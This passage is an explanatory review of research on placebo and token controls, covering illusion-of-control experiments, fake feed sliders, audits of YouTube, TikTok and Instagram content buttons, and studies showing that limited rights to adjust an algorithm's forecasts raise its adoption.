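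*Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?* (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024) repeated that experiment with 3,064 people. Of those who chose a box, 22.0 percent rated the three boxes' chances as unequal, compared with 22.2 percent of those who were assigned a box and 20.7 percent of those who didn't have one yet. The data for chosen and assigned boxes were 50 times as likely if choosing has no effect as if it has one. People who believed more strongly in things like horoscopes, fate and unlucky numbers were much more likely to think that the boxes differed. Gamblers with more symptoms of problem gambling were also more likely to think so.

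Clark and Wohl accept that the act of choosing changes very little. Wohl's view carries some weight here, since he also worked on the 2002 experiments on personal luck. But they suspect that Klusowski and colleagues attacked a straw man, because real lottery players bring beliefs to their choices, such as when they pick birthdays or avoid runs like 1-2-3-4-5-6. Clark and Wohl describe lottery players well, but they concede the main point, because on their account a choice lets people act on an illusion they already have.

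These results undermine one popular argument for placebo controls, that merely offering a choice makes people expect a better outcome. They don't undermine the findings on shocks, noise and carbon dioxide. Participants in those experiments had reason to believe in their control because the experimenter told them it would work, and the researchers measured stress or its after-effects instead of expected winnings.

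Klusowski and colleagues left open whether competition, familiarity or active involvement can cause an illusion of control, as Langer proposed. Of the three, involvement is the most relevant to machines with buttons. Some slot machines have a "stopper" that brakes the reels, although the machine has already determined the result by then. According to Clark and Wohl, many gamblers who win after using it feel strongly that they caused the win. The stopper is a placebo control in the strict sense, and the casino profits if it keeps people playing.

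People may also like choosing for its own sake. *The Inherent Reward of Choice* (Leotti and Delgado, 2011) found that the prospect of making a choice increased activity in brain regions involved in reward. But in their chocolate experiment, Klusowski and colleagues let another 152 people decide whether to choose a chocolate themselves or take a random one, and 69 percent preferred the random one. The four chocolates looked identical, so people had no basis for a choice, and choosing may have felt like a small chore. A dummy thermostat could feel different, because the person turning it knows what she wants and thinks she is getting it.

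### A say that comes too late

In the cases so far, people valued an ineffective control because they thought it worked, or might work. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested one that plainly couldn't. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), students did a task for which the experimenter set a work target. Some gave their opinion before the experimenter decided on the target, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, and students with no say rated it least fair. Those who spoke afterwards came in between, even though the experimenter had already made the decision.

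Having a say after the decision has been made doesn't affect the outcome, just as pressing a dead button doesn't. But it isn't a placebo control, because it doesn't appear to work. The students can't have rated the procedure as fairer because they expected an easier target, unless some of them privately hoped that the experimenter would relent. Lind and colleagues also found that the feeling of control explained only part of the benefit of having a say.

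They explain the rest by suggesting that people look to a procedure for signs of how the group regards them. A manager who asks for an employee's opinion treats it as worth hearing, and the employee may value that respect even if the decision stays the same. Respect can't fully explain this, however, because students who spoke before the decision thought the procedure even fairer. They probably also cared about having some chance to influence the target.

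People may not even need to speak to think a procedure is fair. In *Action or opportunity*, a laboratory experiment with 100 undergraduates, having the opportunity to speak predicted how fair they thought the procedure was, but actually speaking did not. Similarly, in the noise experiments, having a button helped people who never pressed it. An organisation could therefore get credit for holding a consultation even if hardly anybody replies.

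Giving people a say can backfire, though. In the late 1970s the psychologist Robert Folger and his colleagues described a "frustration effect", in which people who have a say and still get a poor result can end up angrier than people who had no say. The risk is greater when they learn that others also consider the result unfair. An employee who had no say can blame a bad decision on the rules, but one who explained her objections and got nowhere may conclude that the manager heard them and didn't care, or that the invitation to speak was a sham.

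The frustration effect turns up less often in experiments than the ordinary benefit of being heard. Folger, Cropanzano and colleagues (1996), in *Elaborating Procedural Fairness*, reviewed conflicting results that had cast doubt on the value of having a say. Laboratory studies may understate the problem because they typically last about an hour and involve only a few decisions, while employees and citizens on the middle rungs of Arnstein's ladder can see their suggestions ignored for years.

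Speaking after the decision, as some students did in the experiment by Lind and colleagues, was as ineffective as the frustrated say that Folger described, but people could reasonably expect different things in the two cases. These students knew the decision had already been made, so they had little reason to feel cheated when the target stayed the same. Inviting people to influence a decision raises their hopes, so they can be disappointed by the result. If expectations make the difference, an organisation that has already made up its mind would do better to admit it before asking for comments.

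### Paying to keep a decision

People give up nothing when they give a fairness rating. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz measured what people would give up to keep the right to decide. Participants played in pairs. One player, the principal, could make a decision that affected both players' earnings or delegate it to the other, the agent. Whoever decided chose a project and how much effort to put into it. More effort cost more but raised the chance of success. Before learning what the agent would do, the principal stated the minimum effort the agent would have to choose for her to delegate.

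At exactly that level, keeping the decision and delegating it should be equally attractive to her. Each option is also a gamble with known chances of known payments. In a second part of the experiment, the researchers presented the two gambles as ordinary lotteries, with no decision right attached, and measured what certain payment the principal considered each one worth. If she cared only about money and risk, she would value them equally. On average, principals valued the lottery from delegating about 17 percent more, so they had required a better gamble before they would give up the decision.

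For example, suppose a principal who keeps the decision gets a gamble worth 100 points to her. With an average premium, she would refuse to delegate until the agent's effort made the alternative worth about 117. If the agent offered a gamble worth 110, she would turn it down, giving up 10 points of value to keep the decision.

A large majority of participants put some value on the right to decide in itself. Dislike of risk can't easily explain this, because the same person valued both lotteries. The premium could have several sources, such as the pleasure of deciding, reluctance to depend on someone else, or the status that comes with authority. In later experiments, teams that reached decisions smoothly placed little or no value on the right to decide, while teams that had trouble agreeing valued it very highly.

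The experiment shows that people value a decision right beyond its effect on their earnings. But the principals' right to decide was real, and using it changed what both players earned, so the experiment doesn't show that people would pay 17 percent, or anything at all, for a control they knew had no effect.

### Outcomes, feelings and standing

A person who asks for control may want a better outcome, the feeling of control, or the standing that comes with a right to decide. The manager who wants to order 600 coats instead of 500 wants a better outcome, and permission to add 10 coats gets her little of it. Someone under stress may mainly want to feel that she can stop whatever is bothering her, and a button that does nothing can give her that feeling as long as she believes it works. Standing means that other people recognise her as someone whose decision, or at least whose opinion, counts.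 She can keep it even when she knows she won't change the result, as the students who spoke too late apparently did, but she loses some of it if she discovers that the invitation to speak was insincere.

In the Dutch desk-fan study, people felt more in control but no more comfortable. A single satisfaction score would not have shown this difference.

A researcher could separate these three explanations by giving everyone the same outcome and telling only some users that their control does nothing. If those users become as dissatisfied as people with no control, the benefit came from believing the control worked. If they remain more satisfied, they probably value the standing it gives them or enjoy choosing. The same question arises when people prefer a social media feed with a slider that does nothing, or accept a forecast only if they are allowed to adjust it.

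The reason a person values control matters in practice because different reasons call for different remedies. An office worker who wants to be warmer needs heat, which a dummy thermostat doesn't provide. If she is bothered that nobody takes her complaints seriously, a prompt and honest reply from the building manager might satisfy her without any thermostat.

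## Software settings that do less than they say

Users can rarely tell whether a feed setting works, because the feed keeps changing anyway. Researchers can test for a placebo effect by building their own feed, adding a slider that doesn't work as labeled, and measuring whether people like the feed more. In the first such experiment, people liked the feed much more with the slider, but a larger retest found almost no difference. Audits of the buttons on YouTube and TikTok have found that most have some effect, though often much less than a user would expect.

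### The popularity slider

In *The Illusion of Control: Placebo Effects of Control Settings*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) studied settings whose effects users can't easily check. They interviewed some people and tested others online, using an experimental Twitter feed with a slider labelled "popularity". In one version, the slider put the tweets in random order. People were more satisfied with the feed when they had a slider, whether it worked or not. The fake slider raised satisfaction by about 1 point on a seven-point scale, according to *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025), a later retest.

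When a tweet didn't match what participants had asked for, they easily found a reason why it fitted the slider's setting after all. For example, someone who asked for popular tweets and got an obscure one might decide that it was popular with a different crowd. Participants also often blamed themselves for mismatches, with both the working slider and the fake one. Because of habits like these, users don't treat the failures of a fake setting as evidence that it doesn't work.

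The same researchers also asked how people managed their real feeds. Here, by contrast, using the platforms' existing settings had little effect on how satisfied people were. Many had turned to their own methods, such as scrolling quickly past whatever they didn't want. If any setting could satisfy people just by being there, the platforms' settings should have done so too.

### Four explanations and a retest

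The 2018 result left open why a fake slider would make people happier. Hsu and colleagues, a team that included Vaccaro, considered four explanations and worked out what each one predicts:

- People expect the slider to improve the feed, and this colours their judgement of what they then see. In that case, those who use the slider should feel more in control and be more satisfied as a result.
- People have learned to associate clicking with getting something they want, so the click itself is pleasant. Those who click should then be more satisfied, but they shouldn't feel more in control.
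- People like having the option to step in, as they did with the unused button in the noise experiments. Those who merely see the slider should then feel more in control and be more satisfied, even if they never touch it.
- A shuffled feed is more varied and surprising than one in order of time. Anyone with a shuffled feed should then be more satisfied, with or without a slider.

If the last explanation were right, the 2018 slider would not have been a pure placebo, since it would have made the feed better.

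To tell these explanations apart, Hsu and colleagues randomly assigned people to five groups. The first had no setting and saw tweets in chronological order. The second had no setting and a shuffled feed, which tested the randomness explanation. The third had a working slider with seven positions, each showing a different seventh of the feed based on the tweets' number of likes. The fourth had a fake slider with seven positions, each showing a random seventh. The fifth had a button that swapped the first two items in the feed, which gave people something to click while changing almost nothing. Both sliders were off at first, so people who ignored them saw the same kind of feed as the first group.

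The 762 participants came from a random sample of American households. They chose topics such as sports, news or cute photos, browsed the resulting feed for 60 seconds, and then rated how satisfied and in control they felt.

The five groups were about equally satisfied. The widest gap was between people with the working slider and people with a shuffled feed and no slider. It was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, with a 96 percent probability of being under 0.45. The fake slider's estimated advantage over having no slider, if there was one, was therefore even smaller.

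Only about 30 percent of people who had a slider used it. Using the fake slider raised the estimated chance of feeling in control, as the researchers measured it, from 8 percent to only 12 percent. The working slider did no better. People who felt more in control tended to be more satisfied.

Expectation was the only one of the four explanations whose predictions matched the results. The swap button didn't noticeably raise satisfaction, and neither did shuffling the feed or having a slider without using it. A label gives people a reason to expect something, which may be why a slider can have some effect even though Klusowski and colleagues found that choosing between identical options rarely does. The evidence for expectation is still indirect. Hsu and colleagues chose not to ask people what they expected, because asking can change the answer. They also couldn't assign anyone to use the slider,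 so people who used it may have differed from those who didn't, and the researchers could adjust only for the differences they had measured, such as familiarity with social media.

### Why the effect shrank

Low use can explain part of the drop from 1 point to 0.13. If the whole gain came from the third of people who used the working slider, they gained about 0.4 points on average, which is still less than half of the original effect.

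Hsu and colleagues studied this further with 123 people who browsed their own Twitter feeds, most of them recruited for two follow-up experiments. In one, each person tried the feed with no setting, with the working slider and with the fake one. The other included a slider closer to the 2018 design, which was always on and explained only by the word "Popularity". This time, 60 to 67 percent of people used their sliders. On average, people were still no more satisfied with the working slider than with no slider, and the upper limit for its effect was 0.43 points. If the effect were that large and came entirely from the people who used the slider, they would have gained only about 0.7 points each.

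In the follow-up, people with a slider felt more in control even if they hadn't used it, as the third explanation predicts, but they weren't more satisfied. Hsu and colleagues suspect that people mean two different things by "I felt in control." Those who left the slider alone may mean that they could have changed the feed, while those who used it may mean that they did. Perhaps only the second feeling makes people like a feed more.

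A simpler explanation for the shrinking effect is that the 2018 feed showed only ten tweets at a time. People who never moved the slider saw only those ten, while people who moved it got new ones. Moving the fake slider therefore gave people more to read, even though it didn't control the popularity of the tweets. In the retest, everyone could get more tweets by scrolling down, so the slider lost this advantage. The explanation is plausible, but Hsu and colleagues didn't test it. Researchers could test it directly by giving everyone a button for ten more tweets and checking whether a fake slider still had an effect.

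The retest is also limited because even the working slider hardly pleased anyone. People spending a minute with a feed of cute photos may not care how popular the photos are, and if they don't want the setting, a fake version is unlikely to satisfy them either. A fake setting for something that bothers people, such as upsetting videos, might have a larger effect at first, but they would also have more reason to notice when it failed.

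### Sham assistance and fake power-ups

Other researchers have tested software that people only believed was helping them. These shams show how strong belief in a system can be, although they aren't controls, since the user doesn't operate them. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) gave 369 people word puzzles to solve. They told a third that an AI would watch them through their webcam and choose puzzles of suitable difficulty, another third that the system would adjust to their mistakes, and the rest that they would get no help. There was no AI, and everyone got puzzles of the same difficulty.

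People who thought they had help expected to do better, but their error rates weren't significantly different. In a second experiment, 100 people solved puzzles both with and without the imaginary webcam system. They rated their performance higher when they thought it was on, but again their error rates didn't change significantly. People with higher expectations did solve more puzzles, but that doesn't show that the belief helped them, because people who are good at word puzzles have good reason to expect to do well.

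In *The Illusion of Performance*, Bosch, Welsch and colleagues (2024) lied to 18 people about their screen's refresh rate. Participants thought they had reacted faster on the supposedly faster screen, though their reaction times hadn't changed. The evidence is weak, because a screen that really did refresh four times as often made no measurable difference either. Bosch and colleagues also cite an experiment in which false information about network delay did change how well people played a shooting game. So belief can sometimes affect performance, but it much more reliably affects people's opinion of their performance.

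Video games offer an example closer to the slider. Players of one game felt more immersed when they could collect power-ups that supposedly strengthened their character but did nothing. Hsu and colleagues point out that the players may simply have enjoyed collecting flashy objects, whatever they believed about them. The ten tweets present the same difficulty, because a fake feature can be fun or useful for reasons unrelated to what it promises.

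### YouTube's buttons

Nobody outside the company knows in advance whether the settings on a real platform work. In 2022 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published a test of YouTube's controls that drew on data from 22,722 volunteers, according to its report *Does This Button Work?*. The volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's videos, according to Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*. Mozilla randomly assigned them to groups, and the button worked differently for each group. For four groups, it sent YouTube one of the site's own signals: "dislike", "not interested", "don't recommend channel" or "remove from watch history". For a fifth group, the button sent nothing and served as a placebo against which Mozilla could measure YouTube's controls.

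Mozilla then checked how often YouTube later recommended videos similar to the rejected ones. In the group whose button did nothing, about 2.3 percent of the pairs of a rejected video and a later recommendation were close matches. Android Authority reported that "not interested" reduced such matches by 11 percent, "dislike" by 12 percent and removal from the watch history by 29 percent. "Don't recommend channel" reduced them the most, by 43 percent, according to Gadget Review's *How To Trick The YouTube Algorithm Into Serving You Better Content*, which cites Mozilla's research. YouTube objected that the method ignored how its controls work, according to *The 'You' in YouTube matters very little*.

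The objection is partly fair for "don't recommend channel", which is only supposed to block one channel and did so fairly well. The rejected channel made up about 0.4 percent of later recommendations in the group with the inert button and about 0.1 percent in the group that used "don't recommend channel". The reduction is large, but a user who has told YouTube not to recommend a channel would expect zero.

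*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) reports much higher figures for some of the same buttons. In August 2022, accounts operated by a program each watched 40 videos on one topic, such as atheist criticism of religion or right-wing politics, and then tried 40 times to get rid of that topic by a single method. "Not interested" removed 88 percent of the unwanted recommendations from YouTube's homepage on average, and deleting videos from the watch history removed 77 percent. "Don't recommend channel" removed 49 percent, and most of what remained came from other channels on the same topic. Disliking videos the account had already watched removed 45 percent. Disliking newly recommended videos removed only 30 percent, possibly because the account had to open each video to dislike it and YouTube counted that as interest.

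Differences in how the studies were run could explain why the same "not interested" button removed 88 percent in one and 11 percent in the other. The simulated users pressed it repeatedly on a single topic and watched nothing else in the meantime. Mozilla's volunteers pressed it when they chose to and went on using YouTube, perhaps watching similar videos. Mozilla also counted the recommendations that appear beside a video while it plays, where the buttons have less effect. Liu and colleagues found no significant effect there for any method, but with only 50 recommendations for each combination of topic and method, they could have missed a modest one.

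The two results are compatible if Liu and colleagues measured roughly what the "Not interested" button can do and Mozilla measured what people usually get from it. In that case, the button gives real control to people who press it dozens of times and watch nothing similar, but it is closer to a token control for those who press it now and then.

### Skipping and "Not Interested" on TikTok

TikTok chooses videos largely from what people watch and skip, so every swipe is a kind of control. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared skipping with the app's "Not Interested" button. They trained simulated accounts to show interest in a topic, then copied each account's viewing history onto several new accounts. The copies started out alike, so any later difference came from how each was used or from chance.

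In the first test, cooking videos made up 30.5 percent of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16 percent for accounts that skipped every video (a 47.5 percent reduction), and 4.75 percent for accounts that pressed "Not Interested" (an 84.4 percent reduction). The feeds of accounts that pressed the button were no longer clearly different from those of accounts that had never shown an interest in cooking. Each of these accounts saw 200 videos, so it had only about ten cooking videos to reject. The button worked even though the accounts watched each cooking video before rejecting it.

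Kaplan and colleagues then ran 15 longer tests, five each on cooking, fitness and sports betting. "Not Interested" beat skipping in 10 of them, and the two methods did about equally well in the other 5. Next, some accounts stopped rejecting the topic and began watching it again. The topic came back in 11 of the 15 tests for accounts that had only skipped, and in 5 of the 15 for accounts that had used the button.

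Whether a return like this counts as a failure depends on what the user wanted. Someone who starts watching cooking videos again may well be glad to see more of them. But a person trying to stop gambling may have pressed the button to protect herself from what she would watch in a weak moment, and in one of the five betting tests the button didn't give that protection.

The results also seem to conflict with many TikTok users' complaints that "Not Interested" doesn't work. Kaplan and colleagues think both can be right, because a button can have a measurable effect and still fall short of what people expect. Their simulated accounts were more persistent than most people and had only one interest to get rid of. The button can also be hard to find, since it appears only in the share menu or after a long press on the video.

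Some topics may be harder to remove from a feed than others. *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'?* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025) reports a Washington Post analysis of the viewing histories of nearly 900 American users, covering 14.8 million videos. On average, it took 1.3 skips to undo the effect of watching one full video about cats or politics, but 2.2 for mental health. A woman with obsessive compulsive disorder said that videos about her symptoms were making them worse, and that pressing "not interested" no longer seemed to help. TikTok called the analysis incomplete and said it didn't reflect how the system works. The analysis compared the 50 videos before each view with the 50 after it, so it can't fully separate what TikTok did from what users went on to watch. Kaplan and colleagues didn't test mental health videos, so their result for cooking doesn't show that the woman was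 mistaken.

TikTok also has a "Manage Topics" menu, where users can turn 12 topics up or down. Mental health isn't one of them, so the menu doesn't help a user who wants to see less of it, even if all 12 settings work.

### Instagram and the newest settings

Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) tested 47 safety tools that Meta had announced for teenagers on Instagram, including tools that govern the feed, messages from strangers and time spent on the app. The testers set up accounts for fictional teenagers, parents and malicious adults, and tried each tool in a realistic situation. They rated 30 tools (64 percent) as ineffective or no longer available. The ineffective ones included the setting that is supposed to limit sensitive content. Another 9 tools (19 percent) reduced harm but had notable limitations, and 8 (17 percent) worked as advertised.

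These figures don't show that 64 percent of the tools were placebo controls, because the lowest rating covers both tools that failed and tools that Meta had withdrawn. Teenagers can't find a withdrawn tool, so it can't give them a false sense of control. It could still mislead a parent who reads about it on Meta's list, where the testers found discontinued features that weren't marked as discontinued. Fairplay campaigns for stricter laws on social media, so it has a reason to present the results starkly. Meta said that the audit misrepresents its efforts, TribLive reported.

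Platforms keep adding settings faster than outsiders test them. TikTok has tried out a slider for AI-generated videos alongside its five-level topic settings, according to TechSpot. Instagram now lets English-speaking users adjust the topics in Reels, its feed of short videos, though Social Media Today expects few people to use the option. Nobody seems to have independently audited these settings or those on X (formerly Twitter), so they are best described as unverified. YouTube published a new guide to its viewer controls in March 2026, according to PPC Land (2026), but the main measurements of its buttons are more than four years old and may no longer hold.

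For the older buttons, the audits allow a rough comparison of how much unwanted content each one removed:

| Action | YouTube homepage, simulated users (Liu and colleagues) | YouTube, volunteers (Mozilla) | TikTok, simulated users, cooking (Kaplan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | 88% | 11% | 84% |
| Delete from watch history | 77% | 29% | not tested |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 49% | 43% | not applicable |
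| Dislike | 30–45% | 12% | not tested |
| Skip | not tested | not tested | 48% |

All of these actions have some effect. When ordinary people use them, YouTube's "dislike" and "not interested" buttons have the least, and all of YouTube's buttons may have almost no effect on the videos it suggests while another one is playing.

### Whether users notice

A survey of 300 American adults by Liu and colleagues suggests that weak settings don't work as placebos, since users didn't rate them all highly. People who had used YouTube's buttons against unwanted videos rated their effectiveness from 1 to 5. "Don't recommend channel" got 4.10, deleting from the watch history 3.76, "not interested" 3.42 and "dislike" 2.52. This is almost exactly the order in which the buttons helped Mozilla's volunteers, though "not interested" and "dislike" were nearly tied at the bottom of Mozilla's list. Liu and colleagues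 found a different order with their simulated users. Only 48 to 122 people rated each button, and they may have judged by the labels.

Interview evidence is more mixed. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) examined how people try to steer what platforms recommend. The most common form of deliberate feedback was marking a post "not interested", which 21 participants reported doing. Some of them complained that platforms didn't respond effectively or immediately. They kept using the option despite their doubts, perhaps because it takes almost no effort and might help.

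Many users don't know the better controls exist. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, 94 percent knew about "dislike", but 44 percent were unaware of "not interested", and only 35 percent knew about "don't recommend channel". Mozilla found that design also affects how much feedback people give. People who saw its one-click button gave YouTube more than twice as much feedback as people who had only YouTube's own menus, and they watched no fewer videos. That result was statistically clear only after Mozilla excluded the heaviest users of the buttons.

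Designers can give people a sense of control without a fake setting. In *Am I in Control?*, Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026) changed a TikTok feed so that people had to press play to start each video. With this small but real control, people felt significantly more in charge of what they were doing and kept better track of time.

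## Small adjustment rights that win people over to an algorithm

Letting people make small adjustments to an algorithm's forecasts can persuade many more of them to use it. In the main experiments, the share of people who chose an imperfect forecasting model rose by 21 to 44 percentage points when they could adjust its output, and a limit of two percentiles worked about as well as a limit of ten. Participants knew the limit, so they weren't misled about how little they could change. Later studies mostly confirm the effect, but they used looser limits and simple models, and very little of the evidence on adoption comes from professionals.

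### Why people reject a better forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster when both make the same mistake. Many preferred the human even after watching the algorithm do better. People who hadn't seen the algorithm perform mostly chose to use it, so seeing its mistakes put the others off.

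People may reject algorithms partly because they expect an algorithm to keep making errors but think a person could get everything right. If so, they might accept an imperfect algorithm as long as they could step in when it seemed wrong. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested this idea in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. They knew from earlier research that people's adjustments often make an algorithm's forecasts worse, but reasoned that this harm could be smaller than the benefit of getting people to use the algorithm at all, especially if the adjustments were limited.

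### Three experiments

Participants forecast the percentile ranks of 20 real American high school students on a standardised maths test. They saw nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and how many friends were not going to college. A statistical model built on data from thousands of students made its forecasts from the same facts. The researchers told participants, truthfully, that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. More accurate forecasts earned a larger bonus. In the first two studies, most participants had to decide at the start whether to use the model or rely on their own forecasts for all 20 students.

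Study 1 took place in a university laboratory with 288 people. Only 32 percent chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 76 percent when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73 percent when they could completely overrule any 10 of the 20 forecasts.

Study 2 varied how much 816 online participants could adjust the model. Of those who couldn't adjust it, 47 percent chose it, compared with 71 percent of those who could adjust it by up to 10 percentiles, 71 percent with a limit of 5 and 68 percent with a limit of 2. The results for the three limits did not differ significantly, but with about 200 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a difference of several points.

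People who chose the model in Study 2 adjusted its forecasts by less than the limit on average: 5.0 percentiles when the limit was 10, 2.6 when it was 5 and 1.3 when it was 2. If the tightest limit had frustrated them, they would presumably have moved most forecasts by the full two percentiles.

Study 3 tested whether people would still accept the model after using it and learning how far off their forecasts had been. The researchers assigned 818 people to make 10 forecasts by using the model's forecasts unchanged, adjusting them by up to 10 percentiles, or adjusting them freely. People who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process than those who couldn't, and those with a limit were about as satisfied as those who could adjust freely.

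Everyone then learned their average error and chose a method for 10 more forecasts. About half the people who had been adjusting the model, with or without a limit, kept the same method. Another 30 percent chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12 percent of the people who had to use it unchanged in the first round. The adjusters also had more confidence in the model relative to themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that part of this difference may exist because people who had to use the unchanged model made no forecasts of their own, so they hadn't learned how inaccurate theirs would be.

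### How much two percentiles can change

The two-percentile limit in Study 2 also limits how much an adjustment can help or hurt. Suppose the model forecasts f, the user adds an adjustment a, and the student's true rank is s. Then:

change in error = |f + a − s| − |f − s|

An adjustment can't change a forecast's error by more than the size of the adjustment. If the model puts a student at the 60th percentile and the true rank is 75, the error is 15. Moving the forecast to 62 reduces the error to 13, and moving it to 58 raises it to 17. The same limit applies to the average error over 20 students. If the model's average error is 17.5, a user who moves every forecast by two percentiles could lower it to 15.5 at best or raise it to 19.5 at worst. People moved forecasts by 1.33 percentiles on average, which gives a range of about 16.2 to 18.8.

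The bonus was even harder to change. Participants earned 50 cents for an average error of up to 5 percentiles and 10 cents less for each additional 5, with no bonus above 25. A change of at most two percentiles can cross only one of these steps, so the adjustments could raise or lower the bonus by at most 10 cents. If the model was exactly as accurate as advertised, the adjustments couldn't affect the bonus at all, because every average error from 15.5 to 19.5 earns 20 cents. Participants therefore had only token control over the accuracy of the forecasts and the size of their bonus.

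Whether people used the model made a much bigger difference. In the second round of Study 3, people who relied on themselves missed by 24.5 percentiles on average, and people who used the model alone missed by 18.2. The 6.3-percentile gap is more than three times the largest change a two-percentile adjustment can make. People chose their own method in that round, so the groups may have differed in ability. But in the first two studies, people who couldn't adjust the model did worse because fewer of them used it, not because they were worse forecasters.

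Combining these errors with the choices in Study 2 gives a rough estimate of the overall effect. If 47 percent of people use the model and the rest rely on themselves, the average error is:

0.47 × 18.2 + 0.53 × 24.5 = 21.5 percentiles

If 68 percent of people use the model, the average error falls to 20.2, an improvement of about 1.3 percentiles. Adjustments averaging 1.33 percentiles could cancel at most 0.9 percentiles of that improvement, if every one went in the wrong direction. So the right to adjust improves the results mainly by changing who uses the model.

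Looser limits on adjustments can make predictions less accurate. In the second round of Study 3, people who could adjust the model's predictions by up to 10 percentiles missed by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as the model alone, while people who could adjust them freely missed by 20.3.

### What participants knew

Participants in these experiments knew how little control they had. Before they chose, the researchers told them the exact limit and made them type a sentence stating it. Participants also knew that the model's average error was 17.5 percentiles, so anyone in the two-percentile group could see that the permitted change was small by comparison.

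Dietvorst and colleagues don't report warning participants that adjustments often make forecasts worse. A participant could therefore have understood the limit on her adjustments and still overestimated how much they would help. Any judgment about whether it is manipulative to win people over this way has to start from the fact that these participants knew the limit.

### The advice to managers

Dietvorst and colleagues advise managers not to present an algorithm as an all-or-nothing choice. Employees who must follow an imperfect algorithm exactly may become dissatisfied or press for a change, but they are likely to accept one they can adjust within limits. If limits aren't practical, the researchers think even unlimited adjustment can improve forecasts, because it gets people to look at the algorithm's answer first.

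Massey said more bluntly in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, that because people's opinions usually make a model worse, the ideal is to give them "as little control as possible" without losing their support. Simmons added that limiting people to small changes limits the damage they can do.

Massey and Simmons gave examples that involve quite different amounts of control. Massey described graduate schools that rank applicants with a model but remain free to move anyone up or down. Staff were sceptical at first but gradually came to follow the model almost entirely. They still have real control, since they could reorder the whole list. Simmons imagined a self-driving car with an override that is awkward to use and that nobody has ever needed. He predicted that the override would make people more willing to get in, much as the button nobody pressed helped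 people in the noise experiments. If the override worked, it would be real control even if nobody used it, as an unused veto is.

### Replications

Other researchers have found the same effect with different tasks. In *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* (Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues, 2021), 157 students in Germany forecast an artificial share price that averaged €100. The share who chose to use the computer's forecasts was 44 percent when they couldn't change them and 69 percent when they could adjust each one by up to €5. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 280 people on predicting hourly bike rentals. Letting people adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bikes raised the share choosing the model from 51 to 74 percent.

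How tight a limit is depends on the size of the model's usual error:

| Experiment | Limit | Limit as a share of the model's average error | Chose the model, no adjustment | Chose the model, with adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, Study 1 | 10 percentiles | 57% | 32% | 76% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, Study 2 | 10 percentiles | 57% | 47% | 71% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, Study 2 | 5 percentiles | 29% | 47% | 71% |
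| Dietvorst and colleagues, Study 2 | 2 percentiles | 11% | 47% | 68% |
| Gubaydullina and colleagues | €5 | 37% | 44% | 69% |
| Bohlen and colleagues | 50 bikes | 63% | 51% | 74% |

Neither replication used a limit nearly as tight as two percentiles. An adjustment of 50 bikes is large when average demand is 190 and the model is typically off by 80. The replications therefore support the claim that an adjustment right attracts users, but the evidence that a tiny right works as well as a larger one comes mostly from Study 2.

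Another replication, Cheng's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (which shares its main title with the original paper), recruited people on two online platforms. It only partly confirmed the effect and reported problems reproducing it. Cheng also tested control over how the model is made. Letting people choose the training algorithm reduced their aversion, but letting them change the inputs did not. Combining control over the model's design with control over its output worked no better than either alone.

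The German experiment also let one group choose how much weight the computer gave to market sentiment, one of its four inputs, and 58 percent of that group chose the computer. Gubaydullina and colleagues conclude that people want the final say over the result and that influence over the inputs isn't enough. That conclusion is too strong, because with about 50 people per group, 58 percent isn't reliably different from either the 44 or the 69 percent in the other groups.

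Explaining the model seems to help less than letting people adjust it. Bohlen and colleagues showed some participants graphs of how the time of day, the temperature and other factors affected the forecast. Of them, 64 percent chose the model, compared with 60 percent of participants who saw no graphs, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The right to adjust forecasts can also make people more willing to use another person's forecasts. In a further experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues with about 2,000 people, the right to adjust by up to five percentiles raised use of the model from 46 to 69 percent and use of another participant's forecasts from 21 to 41 percent. People may dislike committing to any fallible adviser without a way to disagree.

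This helps explain why *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) found a much smaller effect. The study used the same student forecasts, but its 292 participants chose between a model and an equally accurate human adviser. They chose the model 66 percent of the time when they had to accept the advice unchanged, and only 7 points more often when they could adjust it freely. They could adjust the human's advice too, so the right to adjust made both options more attractive. The adjustments also raised the average error slightly, from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles.

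### Professionals and current AI systems

Dietvorst and colleagues said that a study of professional forecasters would be especially informative. The closest test of adoption, *The effects of autonomy in mechanical prediction on perceived stakeholder perceptions* (Neumann, Niessen and colleagues, 2022), recruited 269 people online who had hiring experience. Some predicted applicants' job performance unaided, while others followed a fixed algorithm, adjusted its predictions or chose its weights. Those who could adjust its predictions or choose its weights felt much more in control than those who had to follow it, by 0.96 standard deviations. Their intention to use the method was only 0.28 standard deviations higher, with a plausible range from zero to 0.56.

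As with the students' test scores, adjusting the algorithm's predictions made them less accurate, though still much more accurate than unaided judgement. The correlation between predicted and actual performance was 0.36 for the algorithm alone, 0.28 for people who adjusted its predictions and 0.16 for people working unaided.

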